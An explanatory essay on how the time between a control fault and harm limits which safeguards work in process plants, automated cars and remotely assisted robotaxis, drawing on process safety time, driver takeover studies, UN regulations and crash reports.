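# How the speed of harm limits safety strategies in vehicles, plants and other machines under computer control

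## How much time is there before harm, and why does it decide which safeguards work?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant that computers control through sensors and actuators. Examples include cars with automated steering, aircraft, surgical robots, chemical plants and the electricity grid. Physics determines how quickly a wrong output from the computer turns into motion, heat or pressure. The time between the wrong output and the injury can be shorter than a microsecond or longer than a month, and a safeguard that needs more time than that cannot prevent the injury.

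These systems run in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as a car's position in its lane or the pressure in a vessel. A computer works out a command from the measurements, an actuator such as a steering motor or a valve carries it out, and the sensors measure again. In most controllers now in use, the computer follows a formula or a set of rules that an engineer wrote. A learning-based controller uses a function, usually a neural network, that someone fitted to data or a program found by trial and error. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks in a driving simulator to turn a camera image of the road into a steering angle five times a second. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a network how it will steer in fog, so engineers have to drive it in fog or calculate its response.

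A safeguard also needs a safe state to bring the machine to, meaning a condition in which the system can remain without unreasonable risk. For a chemical plant, this is often a closed valve and a stopped pump. Many plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only for this purpose. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), India's unchanged adoption of the first edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511-1, that system must place the process in a safe state or keep it there. A car in the fast lane is harder to bring to a safe state. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a BMW design that must keep driving after a failure, using a second set of computers, brakes and steering, because switching off does not immediately bring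 the car to a safe state.

Design-time interventions, such as a speed limit in the software, a thicker vessel wall or a proof about the controller, are in place before the machine starts. Run-time interventions, such as an emergency trip, a component that corrects commands or a driver who grabs the wheel, act while the machine operates. They usually begin after something has started to go wrong, so only they have to act quickly enough to prevent the harm.

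### Four strategies and a claim about time

Engineers classified their safeguards long before neural networks were used in control loops. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and groups them into four categories. Inherently safe design removes the hazard itself, as when an airship is built without hydrogen. Safety reserves add strength or distance beyond what the expected load requires; *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge designed for twice its maximum load. Safe fail means that the system may stop working but does not become dangerous when it does. The classic example is a valve that releases steam from a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Procedural safeguards, such as operator training, lie outside the machine's own working.

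Hansson's earlier list had a chain of independent barriers instead of the procedures in the later one, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports a division into inherent, passive, active and procedural measures. None of these lists sorts safeguards by speed, although speed matters a great deal to some safeguards and not at all to others. Keeping hydrogen out of the airship requires no reaction time, but the boiler valve has to open before the boiler bursts, and the trained operator needs time to notice, think and act.

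Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, carried the four strategies over to learned models, and there time does come in. Their version of safe fail starts from the reject option: the model reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction, and a person examines the case and decides. They would also send to a person any input with a rare combination of features, since the model's confidence means little in regions where it saw no training examples. Both forms of hand-over, they write, suit applications with sufficiently long time scales. At the scale of milliseconds only something like a dead man's switch applies, a device that stops the operation in a reasonable manner. (The original is a handle that a train driver must keep hold of; if the driver falls asleep and lets go, the train brakes.)

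The claim takes up two sentences, and no measurement supports it. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), an earlier paper with the same four strategies and the same hand-over to a person, does not make it. The claim seems plausible, but it doesn't address the wide range between "milliseconds" and "sufficiently long", and stopping may not be the only option left when a person can't take over. A few pages later, Varshney and Alemzadeh mention self-driving cars that switch to a backup system when the main software's confidence drops. "Working on the scale of milliseconds" is also ambiguous. It could mean how often the computer issues a command or how soon somebody gets hurt, and the two can differ by a factor of a thousand.

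Claims of this sort can be tested because several industries have calculated for decades how long they have before something breaks, though they do not all measure that time from the same moment.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The process industry calls the time before harm "process safety time". It is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, such as an explosion, an overflow or a burst pipe, if the safety function doesn't act. EEMUA, a British association of engineering equipment users, takes this definition from the general standard IEC 61508-2.

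Engineers who have to buy valves find it less useful than it looks to count the available time from the initial failure. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of the committee that writes IEC 61511, explained why in a podcast recorded in January 2025, using the example of a reactor that loses its cooling. After the pump fails, coolant keeps flowing through the pipes for a while. Then heat builds up, and the temperature rises past its normal range and eventually reaches the trip point, the value at which the safety function is supposed to act. The sensor registers this late because it sits in a metal sleeve, a thermowell, which has to warm up first. Minutes may have passed since the pump failed, and the safety function could not have used any of them. It has only the time between the sensor reading the trip value and the vessel rupturing.

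Marszal's committee wants to name that remainder "maximum equipment response time" and use it in place of process safety time in the requirement. He expected a new edition within a year or so. The set of IEC 61511 documents that the IEC (2026) published in February 2026 still contained the 2016 text of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment, so the older term remains official. Some engineers keep the older term but start the interval later. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures process safety time from the trip point because the time of the initiating event may be unknown. (A "SIF" is a safety instrumented function, one job of the safety instrumented system, such as closing a particular valve on high pressure.) Two engineers can therefore correctly quote different process safety times for the same vessel if they use different starting points.

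Charlie Gould, a process engineer at Fluor, reported a refinery case in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) that shows how much the available time matters. He splits process safety time into the time before the trip and the time available after it. In this refinery, water sprays cool steam before it enters old carbon-steel pipework with a design temperature of 280°C. In a dynamic simulation where all the spray water failed, the steam reached the trip setting of 400°C after 3 minutes 47 seconds. The pipe wall reached its limit 1 minute 19 seconds later, 5 minutes 6 seconds after the failure. Gould estimated that the safety function needs 15 to 60 seconds. He concluded that the time after the trip should be enough, but that the instrumentation engineer would have to confirm it.

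If only the high-pressure spray water fails, the failure is less severe and the total time is longer, at 6 minutes 56 seconds, but the safety function has a few seconds less to act. The steam passes a lower trip setting after 44 seconds. The designers then added a five-minute delay so that the ordinary control system could recover and avoid a needless refinery shutdown. Someone who knew only the total time might buy a valve that takes three minutes to close, which would be too slow because only 1 minute 12 seconds remain after the delay.

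Car makers use a different term, the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2018 edition of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, which defines the interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. This interval also starts at the fault. Because it is a minimum, it is set by the worst driving situation that the engineers consider. It ends when a hazardous event becomes possible, which may be well before a collision.

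That end point is imprecise. A test engineer can inject a fault and record the instant, but Jones and colleagues observe that engineers commonly use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distances, relative speeds and road conditions, with a threshold at which the hazardous event counts as begun. People still have to use judgement to agree on the threshold, but others can now see that judgement and dispute it. An earlier proposal for commercial trucks is simpler. Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, first decide how far a malfunction may move the truck, and then use the equations of motion to convert that distance into a time.

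Schmid and colleagues list such intervals for the BMW system. If the main driving channel fails, the car must have a working fallback active within 200 milliseconds. The interval is 0 milliseconds for other goals, including that the automated mode must never switch itself off by mistake. That leaves no time to react at run time, so the protection against such failures must be built into the design before the car leaves the factory.

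### What the response has to fit into the interval

The time before harm must be compared with the safeguard's response time, which is how long it needs to detect the problem, decide, and complete its action. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which applies the automotive scheme to networked devices, marks four instants: when the fault occurs, when the system detects it, when the reaction ends, and when the fault tolerant time interval runs out. The fault detection time runs from the first instant to the second, and the fault reaction time runs from the second to the third. Together they must fit inside the interval. Engineers decide how to divide it; Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, found very little guidance on that in ISO 26262.

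In a plant, the response time is divided among the sensor, the logic solver (the safety computer) and the final element, usually a valve. The default specification at Kenexis is ten seconds, with one for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the valve. A typical pressure transmitter or safety computer needs only 100 to 300 milliseconds, but valves are heavy and take longer. Marszal's rule of thumb is one second per inch of valve size, so a six-inch valve takes about six seconds. A 30-inch valve may need thirty, which brings the whole function to 32. A faster computer would shorten the total only slightly, because the decision takes up little of it.

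Detection can be the slow step instead. The PTQ article gives a typical thermowell response time of 5 to 40 seconds. If the vessel gives only five seconds' warning, a trip that relies on a thermowell has failed before the valve receives any signal. The designer must then measure something that responds faster, perhaps pressure, or prevent the hazard another way.

In *Process Safety Time (PST)* (June 2026), Apipol Soponpalarom of Chevron Thailand reported that the company had found multiple cases in which the safeguard needed more time than the process allowed. Soponpalarom attributes them to delays that the original calculation left out and operating conditions that had drifted since the design, both of which are plausible causes. The paper doesn't give the number of cases or the size of the shortfalls, so it can't show how common the problem is.

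Most engineers leave a margin, usually by requiring the response to take less than half of the process safety time. Few can explain why. Marszal has met people who derive the rule from the sampling theorem of signal processing, but he rejects it, arguing that the response only has to take less than the time available. Dearden takes the margin more seriously and considers its purpose.

Dearden's reason for the margin is that equipment ages. A safety function that takes ten seconds when new will slow down as valves stick from deposits, seals swell, and sensors in dirty service grow sluggish. The margin has to cover this slowdown until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition, a period he calls the mission time. Yet the half rule doesn't account for the mission time, the equipment or what flows through it. If the response takes half the available time on the first day and the mission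 lasts ten years, the rule allows a slowdown of about 7 per cent a year compounded, or 10 per cent a year in a straight line. The compounded figure is 14 per cent a year for a five-year mission and 3.5 per cent for a twenty-year one.

Dearden would replace the rule with a sum of response times. Each part of the function has a response time T when new, which grows at an annual rate G. After M years, the response time is T × e^(GM) if the growth compounds, or T × (1 + GM) if it is linear. The total for the three parts must stay below the process safety time, less an allowance for error in the trip setting. For G, he suggests 0.5 per cent for electronics, 2 per cent for sensors and valves in clean service, and 7 per cent compounded where fouling is likely and there is no data yet.

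For the ten-second function, the half rule would always require 20 seconds of process safety time, but the response time given by the sum can be well below or well above that. With a clean sensor and valve and a mission of ten years, the response grows to about 12 seconds. A process that allows 15 seconds would therefore be acceptable, even though it fails the half rule. In fouling service, the same function takes about 19 seconds after ten years, so 20 seconds is just enough. If the fouling equipment stays in place for twenty years, the response takes nearly 38 seconds, almost twice what the rule provides for.

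The growth rates are the weak point, because Dearden offers them only "for want of anything better". He regards a doubling of response time over ten years as a reason to question the design. He suggests replacing his rates with ones calculated from response times measured at each proof test, with early tests after three, six and twelve months. The case against the half rule does not depend on his figures, because a fixed fraction cannot be right for both a solid-state switch and a valve in a line that clogs.

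A simpler mistake in applying the rule is to halve the wrong interval. In the refinery's less severe failure, half the process safety time counted from the failure is 3 minutes 28 seconds, but the safety function has only 1 minute 12 seconds.

### A car and a tank

Suppose the side of a car is 0.9 m from the edge of its lane, and a wrong steering command gives the car a constant sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². In t seconds the car drifts ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres, so it crosses the edge after about 0.95 seconds.

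A safeguard has less time than that, because the car is already moving sideways when the safeguard intervenes. Steering back equally hard takes as long to stop that motion as the fault took to create it, and the car drifts just as far again. The counter-steer must therefore begin by the time the car has used half the room, at t² = 0.45, or 0.67 seconds. The car then stops moving sideways exactly at the lane edge, 1.34 seconds after the fault. Counter-steering twice as hard would extend the deadline to 0.77 seconds, provided the tyres grip and no other car is in the way.

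Detection, decision and the lag of the steering motor must all fit into those 0.67 seconds. A surprised driver is too slow, taking roughly 1.5 seconds to perceive and react, according to the literature that Ghalan and colleagues cite. The available time grows only with the square root of distance, so four times the room gives twice the time.

Ghalan and colleagues worked through a version of this with the dimensions of a real car. A Tesla Model 3 is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors, which leaves 0.668 m on each side in a 3.5 m lane. If a car with wheelbase L is travelling at speed v, a steering error of δ radians lasting T seconds makes it drift v²T²δ / 2L. At 20 miles per hour, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 m in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues fitted the 1.85 seconds to the steering bias at which their simulated cars began to leave the lane on one highway, then used it unchanged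 on a second road. Under the formula, doubling the speed halves the time, so at 40 miles per hour the same error crosses the same distance in 0.93 seconds.

If a tank has 12 m³ of room left and liquid flows in at 1.2 m³ a minute with the outlet shut, it overflows in ten minutes. If the inlet valve fails wide open and the flow rises to 12 m³ a minute, it overflows in one minute. Soponpalarom uses the same calculation for gas vessels, dividing the difference between the safe and the hazardous inventory by the largest credible net inflow.

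Momentum hardly matters here, since the level stops rising when the flow stops. The time available depends on the trip point and the flow. If the high-level trip acts with 3 m³ still free, the safety function has two and a half minutes at the low flow and 15 seconds at the high one. Marszal's ten-second function is fast enough for both when new. The 32-second function with the big valve is fast enough only at the low flow, and at the high flow several cubic metres would spill over the top.

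A design-time measure can also give run-time safeguards more time to work. If the tank's filling line includes a pipe too narrow to let in more than 1.2 m³ a minute, even when a valve fails, the worst-case time before harm rises from one minute to ten. The safeguards are no faster, but an operator who had no chance to prevent the harm may now have one, depending on how quickly the alarm gets attention. In machines of this kind, a safety margin of volume, distance or strength often provides extra time as well.

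Both examples assume that the engineer knows the acceleration or the inflow, but real estimates vary with the method. For one gas separator, Soponpalarom's static calculation gave a process safety time of 5.5 seconds, while a dynamic simulation gave 15.3 seconds, nearly three times as long. A safety function that takes ten seconds would be too slow by the first estimate but fast enough by the second. For a scrubber, a vessel that strips liquid from gas ahead of a compressor, the two methods gave 4.6 and 6.0 seconds. The static calculation errs on the cautious side, as a quick calculation should.

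### The speed of the loop and the speed of the harm

The time before harm is separate from how often the computer runs its control loop. The controller on the tank might read the level several times a second, and the tank would still take ten minutes to overflow. The simulated cars of Ghalan and colleagues issue a steering command every 0.2 seconds, and a steering error takes 1.85 seconds to carry them out of the lane. That leaves about nine chances for a correct command to undo a wrong one. A single bad output in such a system usually does little, so the danger comes from errors that persist.

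Cars on real roads run faster loops. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) cites an estimate that an automated vehicle must classify each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. This is a limit on how long the car can take to process a frame, not a measure of the time before harm, though people sometimes quote such figures as evidence that no human could react in time to help. On the numbers above, harm takes about a second to arrive, which is thirty times as long as the frame but still very little time for a person.

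Loop speed affects safeguards in two ways. First, a check that runs on every frame has to fit within the time for one frame. The object detector in the 2020 paper needs 25.5 of the 33 milliseconds, which leaves 7.5 for everything else, including fault protection. Second, loop speed affects how long detection takes, which is part of the response time. Suppose a monitor raises the alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. At five frames a second, detection may take 0.6 of the 0.67 seconds that the lane example allows, leaving 0.07 seconds for the steering motor. At thirty frames a second, the same three frames take 0.1 seconds.

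Under the reject option, a person answers any case that the model declines to answer. Nobody can do that in a loop that needs an answer every 33 milliseconds, however slowly harm develops, because the next case arrives before the person has seen the first. The loop's speed therefore limits case-by-case hand-over, and the claim of Varshney and Alemzadeh holds for nearly every controller of this kind. But a person can also take over the whole task, as when a driver seizes the wheel or an operator shuts down a unit. This can work even with a fast loop if there is enough time before harm.

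Some harm develops too fast for software to prevent, so the circuit has to correct itself. When two power transistors in series switch off, they should share the voltage equally; otherwise one carries more than its share. *Active Gate Drive with Gate-Drain Discharge Compensation for Voltage Balancing* (2020) describes a circuit in which the transistor turns off in about 125 nanoseconds. The correcting circuit needs up to 33.6 nanoseconds to respond, which leaves 91.4 to balance the voltages. Other harm can take months to develop. Ideally, according to AIChE's *Chemical Hazard Engineering Fundamentals*, reactive chemicals are stored well below the temperature at which self-heating runs away. Where that is not feasible, the reaction should take months or longer to reach its maximum rate, so that the plant uses up the material first.

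The table lists these times in order. They span nearly fourteen powers of ten and don't all measure the same thing, so the third column shows what each one measures.

| System and event | Time | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two power transistors in series switch off unevenly | 91.4 nanoseconds | Window for correction, after the circuit's own delay; not a measured time to damage | *Active Gate Drive with Gate-Drain Discharge Compensation for Voltage Balancing* |
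| Automated car loses its main driving channel | 200 milliseconds | Fault tolerant time interval that the designers specified | Schmid and colleagues |
| Compressor overspeeds | A second or two, perhaps less | Response time that the safety function must achieve | Kenexis |
| Simulated car at 20 mph steers 0.84 degrees wrong | 1.85 seconds | Start of the error to the lane edge, with the horizon fitted in simulation | Ghalan and colleagues |
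| Pressure rises in a gas scrubber | 4.6 to 6.0 seconds | Process safety time, static and dynamic calculation | Soponpalarom |
| Pressure rises in a gas inlet separator | 5.5 to 15.3 seconds | Process safety time, static and dynamic calculation | Soponpalarom |
| Refinery steam line loses all spray water | 5 minutes 6 seconds | Failure to pipe limit; 1 minute 19 seconds of it after the trip point | PTQ |
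| Same line loses high-pressure spray water only | 6 minutes 56 seconds | Failure to pipe limit; 1 minute 12 seconds of it left after the deliberate delay | PTQ |
| Reactive chemical decomposes in storage | Months or longer | Recommended time to maximum reaction rate, where cooler storage is not feasible | AIChE |

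## When is there still time for a person to intervene?

A person acting as a safeguard also needs time to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response, and carry it out. A surprised driver is too slow to correct the drifting car in the lane example, while the operator of the slowly filling tank had up to ten minutes. Many machines fall between these two, and whether a person can intervene in time depends on circumstances such as whether the driver was looking at the road or how far away the valve is.

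The slowest of the four parts differs from one job to the next. A driver can put both hands on the wheel quickly and still not know why the car signalled for help. A plant operator may understand an alarm immediately and then need five minutes to walk to the valve. Measuring only one part is therefore a poor way to judge whether the person can prevent the harm.

### Operators and alarms

In a chemical plant, operators usually intervene in response to an alarm. Engineers assess the risk with layer of protection analysis, a method that lists the independent safeguards between a failure and an accident and multiplies their failure probabilities. An operator's response can count as a safeguard if the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that failed, the operator knows which action to take, and enough time remains to take it. Analysts usually assume that such a response fails one time in ten.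 If a tank's inlet valve sticks open once in ten years and the operator is the only safeguard, they expect an overflow once in a hundred years.

Companies set their own minimum for how long an operator must have to respond. Ten minutes is common for a simple action from the control room, and some companies require 20 or more, particularly if someone has to go out into the plant. An operator who has less than the minimum may still act in time, but the plant's designers can't rely on it, so the analyst calculates the risk as though nobody were there.

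The ten-minute minimum is counted from when the alarm sounds. The slowly filling tank has ten minutes of room in total, so if its high-level alarm sounds when half the room is gone, the operator has only five minutes. The designer could set the alarm lower, though this would cause more false alarms during ordinary filling, or halve the inflow with a narrower pipe. The refinery's steam line, with little more than a minute left after the trip point, falls far short of the minimum.

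The one-in-ten figure is a convention, not a measurement from the control room in question. It also depends on the operator being able to tell which alarm matters. When one failure sets off dozens of alarms, the operator notices the trouble at once but may spend the whole ten minutes finding the cause.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a software function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall. A single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

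Boeing's safety assessment had relied on the pilots to recognise an unwanted nose-down movement promptly and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in September 2019. Boeing had produced the nose-down movement in its supporting simulator tests, but not the sensor fault that would cause it in flight, so the test pilots did not face the fault's other effects, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

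The tests showed how pilots respond when the movement of the nose is the main thing wrong. They did not measure how long a crew needs to find the cause when several warnings occur at once, as the crews in both accidents had to do. A response time from a test is useful only if the person tested has to notice and understand the same things as the person in the accident.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. In almost all of the studies, volunteers sat in a driving simulator with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals while the car drove itself. Then the car asked them to take over, or something happened on the road, and the simulator recorded how long they took to brake, steer or press a button.

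The 520 average takeover times in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), have a mean of 2.72 seconds. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that range is due to differences in the tasks. In one of the quickest experiments, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, the car gave a 60-second countdown to the takeover, and people took about 20 seconds to take control.

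Drivers take over faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which looked at the time budget, meaning how long the car gives its driver before it reaches its limit. Drivers with a budget of 3 seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds took 3.04. Drivers may cope less well than the short times suggest, though, because someone who responds in 1.14 seconds has had very little time to look around.

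Drivers also responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, if they weren't holding a device or looking at some other task, and if the request came as a sound or a vibration. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, point out in their lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer than the means and that collisions come from the outliers. In the 14 studies in the meta-analysis that reported both figures, the mean was about 1.123 times the median, because a few slow people pull the mean up.

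If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, as reaction times often do, that ratio determines their spread. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42 seconds. About one driver in 20 then takes longer than 5.3 seconds, and about one in 70 takes longer than 7 seconds, the time that many experiments allow. These estimates are rough because they apply one ratio to an average of very different experiments. Still, a manufacturer with a hundred thousand cars on the road would have to plan for drivers who take longer than 7 seconds.

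### Touching the wheel and driving well

Liang and colleagues found that researchers use "takeover time" in two ways. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel or a finger presses the button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, typically a noticeable turn of the wheel or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. The time to get the hands in place varies little between traffic situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. It covers the last of the four parts and excludes most of the driver's thinking.

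A driver taking over makes the first deliberate input before having the car under control. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, gave 40 drivers either 3 or 5 seconds to avoid an obstacle and divided their responses into reaction, control and recovery phases. Takeover time, as usually measured, covers only the reaction phase.

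Some factors affect how well a driver controls the vehicle after taking over but not how quickly he takes over. The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists the time budget, earlier practice, handheld tasks and failures without warning as significant influences on takeover time. Its list for the quality of control afterwards is longer and also includes trust, fatigue and alcohol. A tired or drunk driver may take over about as fast as anyone else and then steer badly, so he could pass a test that measures only takeover time.

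Liang and colleagues estimated how much extra time drivers need by subtracting their takeover times from the time budgets that various studies recommended. The extra time averaged 6.00 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 312 m in those 8.65 seconds. In one study that compared margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the smallest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

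The review does not recommend making that a fixed rule. Recommended budgets in the literature range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies judged success differently. In one, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Too long a budget can also do harm, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the current driver will need and add a margin. That seems sensible for roadworks marked on a map, but it can't help when a lorry loses its load 100 m ahead, because the car couldn't have asked the driver any sooner.

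Recent work also suggests that the prediction will be difficult. *Highly automated driving*, published in December 2025, tested people's attention and mental abilities and then looked at who crashed during a takeover. Working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, was the main predictor of avoiding a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This fits the idea that understanding the situation is the difficult part, but a dashboard camera can detect a phone in someone's hand much more easily than it can measure working memory. Oddly, people who were better at suppressing an impulse crashed more often, perhaps because they also held back a swerve that they needed.

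### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their own lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h. While the system is active, it drives the car, and the driver may watch something on the car's own screen.

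When the system can't continue driving, it issues a transition demand, a formal request for the driver to take over. It must immediately switch off any film the driver is watching and make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in those 10 seconds.

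While the driver gets ready to take over, the automated system must keep steering and maintain its distance from other traffic. The rule doesn't guarantee that the 361 m covered in that time will be clear. If something appears too close for braking at 5 m/s² to prevent a collision, the system must brake harder or swerve by itself. From 130 km/h, stopping at 5 m/s² takes 7.2 seconds and 130 m, so the system must deal with a stationary obstacle first detected at 130 m or less without relying on the driver.

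If an event is known in advance, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, the automated driving system must alert the driver to take over early enough that the car can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For sudden rain or missing lane markings, the system must alert the driver as soon as it detects them. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking, the car may start to stop immediately, so the driver has no guaranteed time to take over.

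Ten seconds looks reasonable given the measurements. By the rough lognormal calculation, only about one driver in 600 would fail to make a first input within that time. If a driver also needs 4 seconds of margin after that input, the input has to come within 6 seconds, and about 3 per cent of drivers would be too late. The rule therefore gives most drivers enough time and depends on the automatic stop for the rest.

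Intervention also depends on the driver being awake and in the seat. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the belt, the system must issue a transition demand. The driver counts as available only after meeting at least two criteria, such as blinking or deliberately moving their head, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning and must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. If a driver passes out immediately after meeting the criteria and the car takes the longest time allowed at each step, 30 seconds pass before the warning, another 15 before the demand and another 10 before the car may start to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at full speed travels almost 2 km. This arrangement therefore suits only systems that can drive safely on their own for a minute.

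### Remote drivers and remote advisers

Driverless taxis and trucks have nobody in the driver's seat, so the companies that run them employ people in offices to help. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that its remote staff can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway. Five other companies told the senator that they divide the work in a similar way.

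Tesla was the exception. Its March 2026 reply describes direct remote control as a last resort for moving a stuck car. The operator can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph.

The difference between driving and advising decides how much a network delay matters. A remote driver's picture of the road arrives late, and the command then takes time to travel back. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the 2026 report on the inquiry, cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It collected these figures from the companies, none of which uses them for ordinary remote driving:

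| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, where given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back to the car | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla did not report their delays. If Motional's delays are added to the 1.5 seconds that a surprised driver needs to react, a remote driver's braking command would reach the car 1.88 seconds after the danger appeared. In that time the car would travel 8.4 m at 10 mph and 34 m at 40 mph. Eliminating the network delay would save only 0.38 seconds. Tesla's speed limit reduces the distance travelled much more, and because it is set in advance, it works however slowly the operator reacts.

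Limiting the speed of remote driving doesn't prevent every collision. In July 2025 a remote operator in Austin took over a Tesla robotaxi that wouldn't move, accelerated, and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove a robotaxi into a barricade at a construction site. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. They were travelling at 8 and 9 mph, both under the limit. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third crash, in May 2026, in which an operator helping a car out of a dead-end street hit a tree stump in the grass at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

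At 2 mph a car moves only 1.7 m in 1.88 seconds, so the operator in Houston probably had time to stop. Tesla describes the stump as hidden, which suggests that the operator never noticed it. A camera view gives no feel for the slope or for what lies in the grass, and a faster connection wouldn't change that. Crash reports leave out interventions that ended without a crash, so Electrek's finding that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often operators crash. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate that rate.

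Advice takes much longer than the network delay. Waymo says in its reply that a car gets an answer to its question in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the person needs to look and respond. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one person for every 43 cars. That is enough because the cars keep driving while they wait for advice, but it would be far too few if each car needed a driver.

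No remote adviser can prevent a collision that is one second away, and Waymo says that its cars' requests for guidance aren't meant for avoiding collisions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that every millisecond counts when a car asks for guidance in a dangerous situation, and it criticises Waymo because the delay is 100 milliseconds longer for its staff in the Philippines than for those in the US. This criticism seems misplaced, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference if an answer takes several seconds.

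The report's other objection is harder to answer. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker, although the companies promise that a car will reject bad advice. Even if the wrong answer arrived quickly, the car had to detect the error.

### Does supervision get worse as automation gets better?

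A person can take over within three seconds only if they are also ready to do so, and good automation may make that less likely. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. Its introduction acknowledges that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. Some may even come to think that the car drives itself. Professional supervisors can become inattentive too. In 2018, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was looking at her phone shortly before the car killed a pedestrian.

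Crashes can become rarer even if the driver supervises less closely, because a better system makes fewer mistakes. The result depends on how many of those mistakes the driver misses. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses one in 100 of them. That gives one crash every 100,000 km. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 km, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five. There is now a crash every 50,000 km, so crashes are twice as frequent even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. The improvement reduces crashes only if the share of missed mistakes grows by less than a factor of ten.

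Takeover experiments can't supply the real figures for this calculation, because they rarely give drivers time to get bored. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a Delft simulator study in which a car travelling at 100 km/h issued a takeover request 7 seconds before a collision. A memory task kept the participants distracted, but each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started, and each person went through nine of them, so they would have expected the later ones. A driver on a real motorway may not have had a request for months, and Zhang and colleagues found that recent practice makes people faster.

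Car makers reply that monitoring can keep the driver engaged. If a camera detects the driver looking at a phone and a warning makes him put it down, that removes one of the conditions that lengthened takeover times in the meta-analysis. An alert that sounds or vibrates also saves time. Under the United Nations rule for assistance systems, the car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, warn an inattentive driver, and stop if there is no response. In the example above, if monitoring cut the share of mistakes missed from one in five to one in 20, there would be one crash every 200,000 km, which would make the better software worth having.

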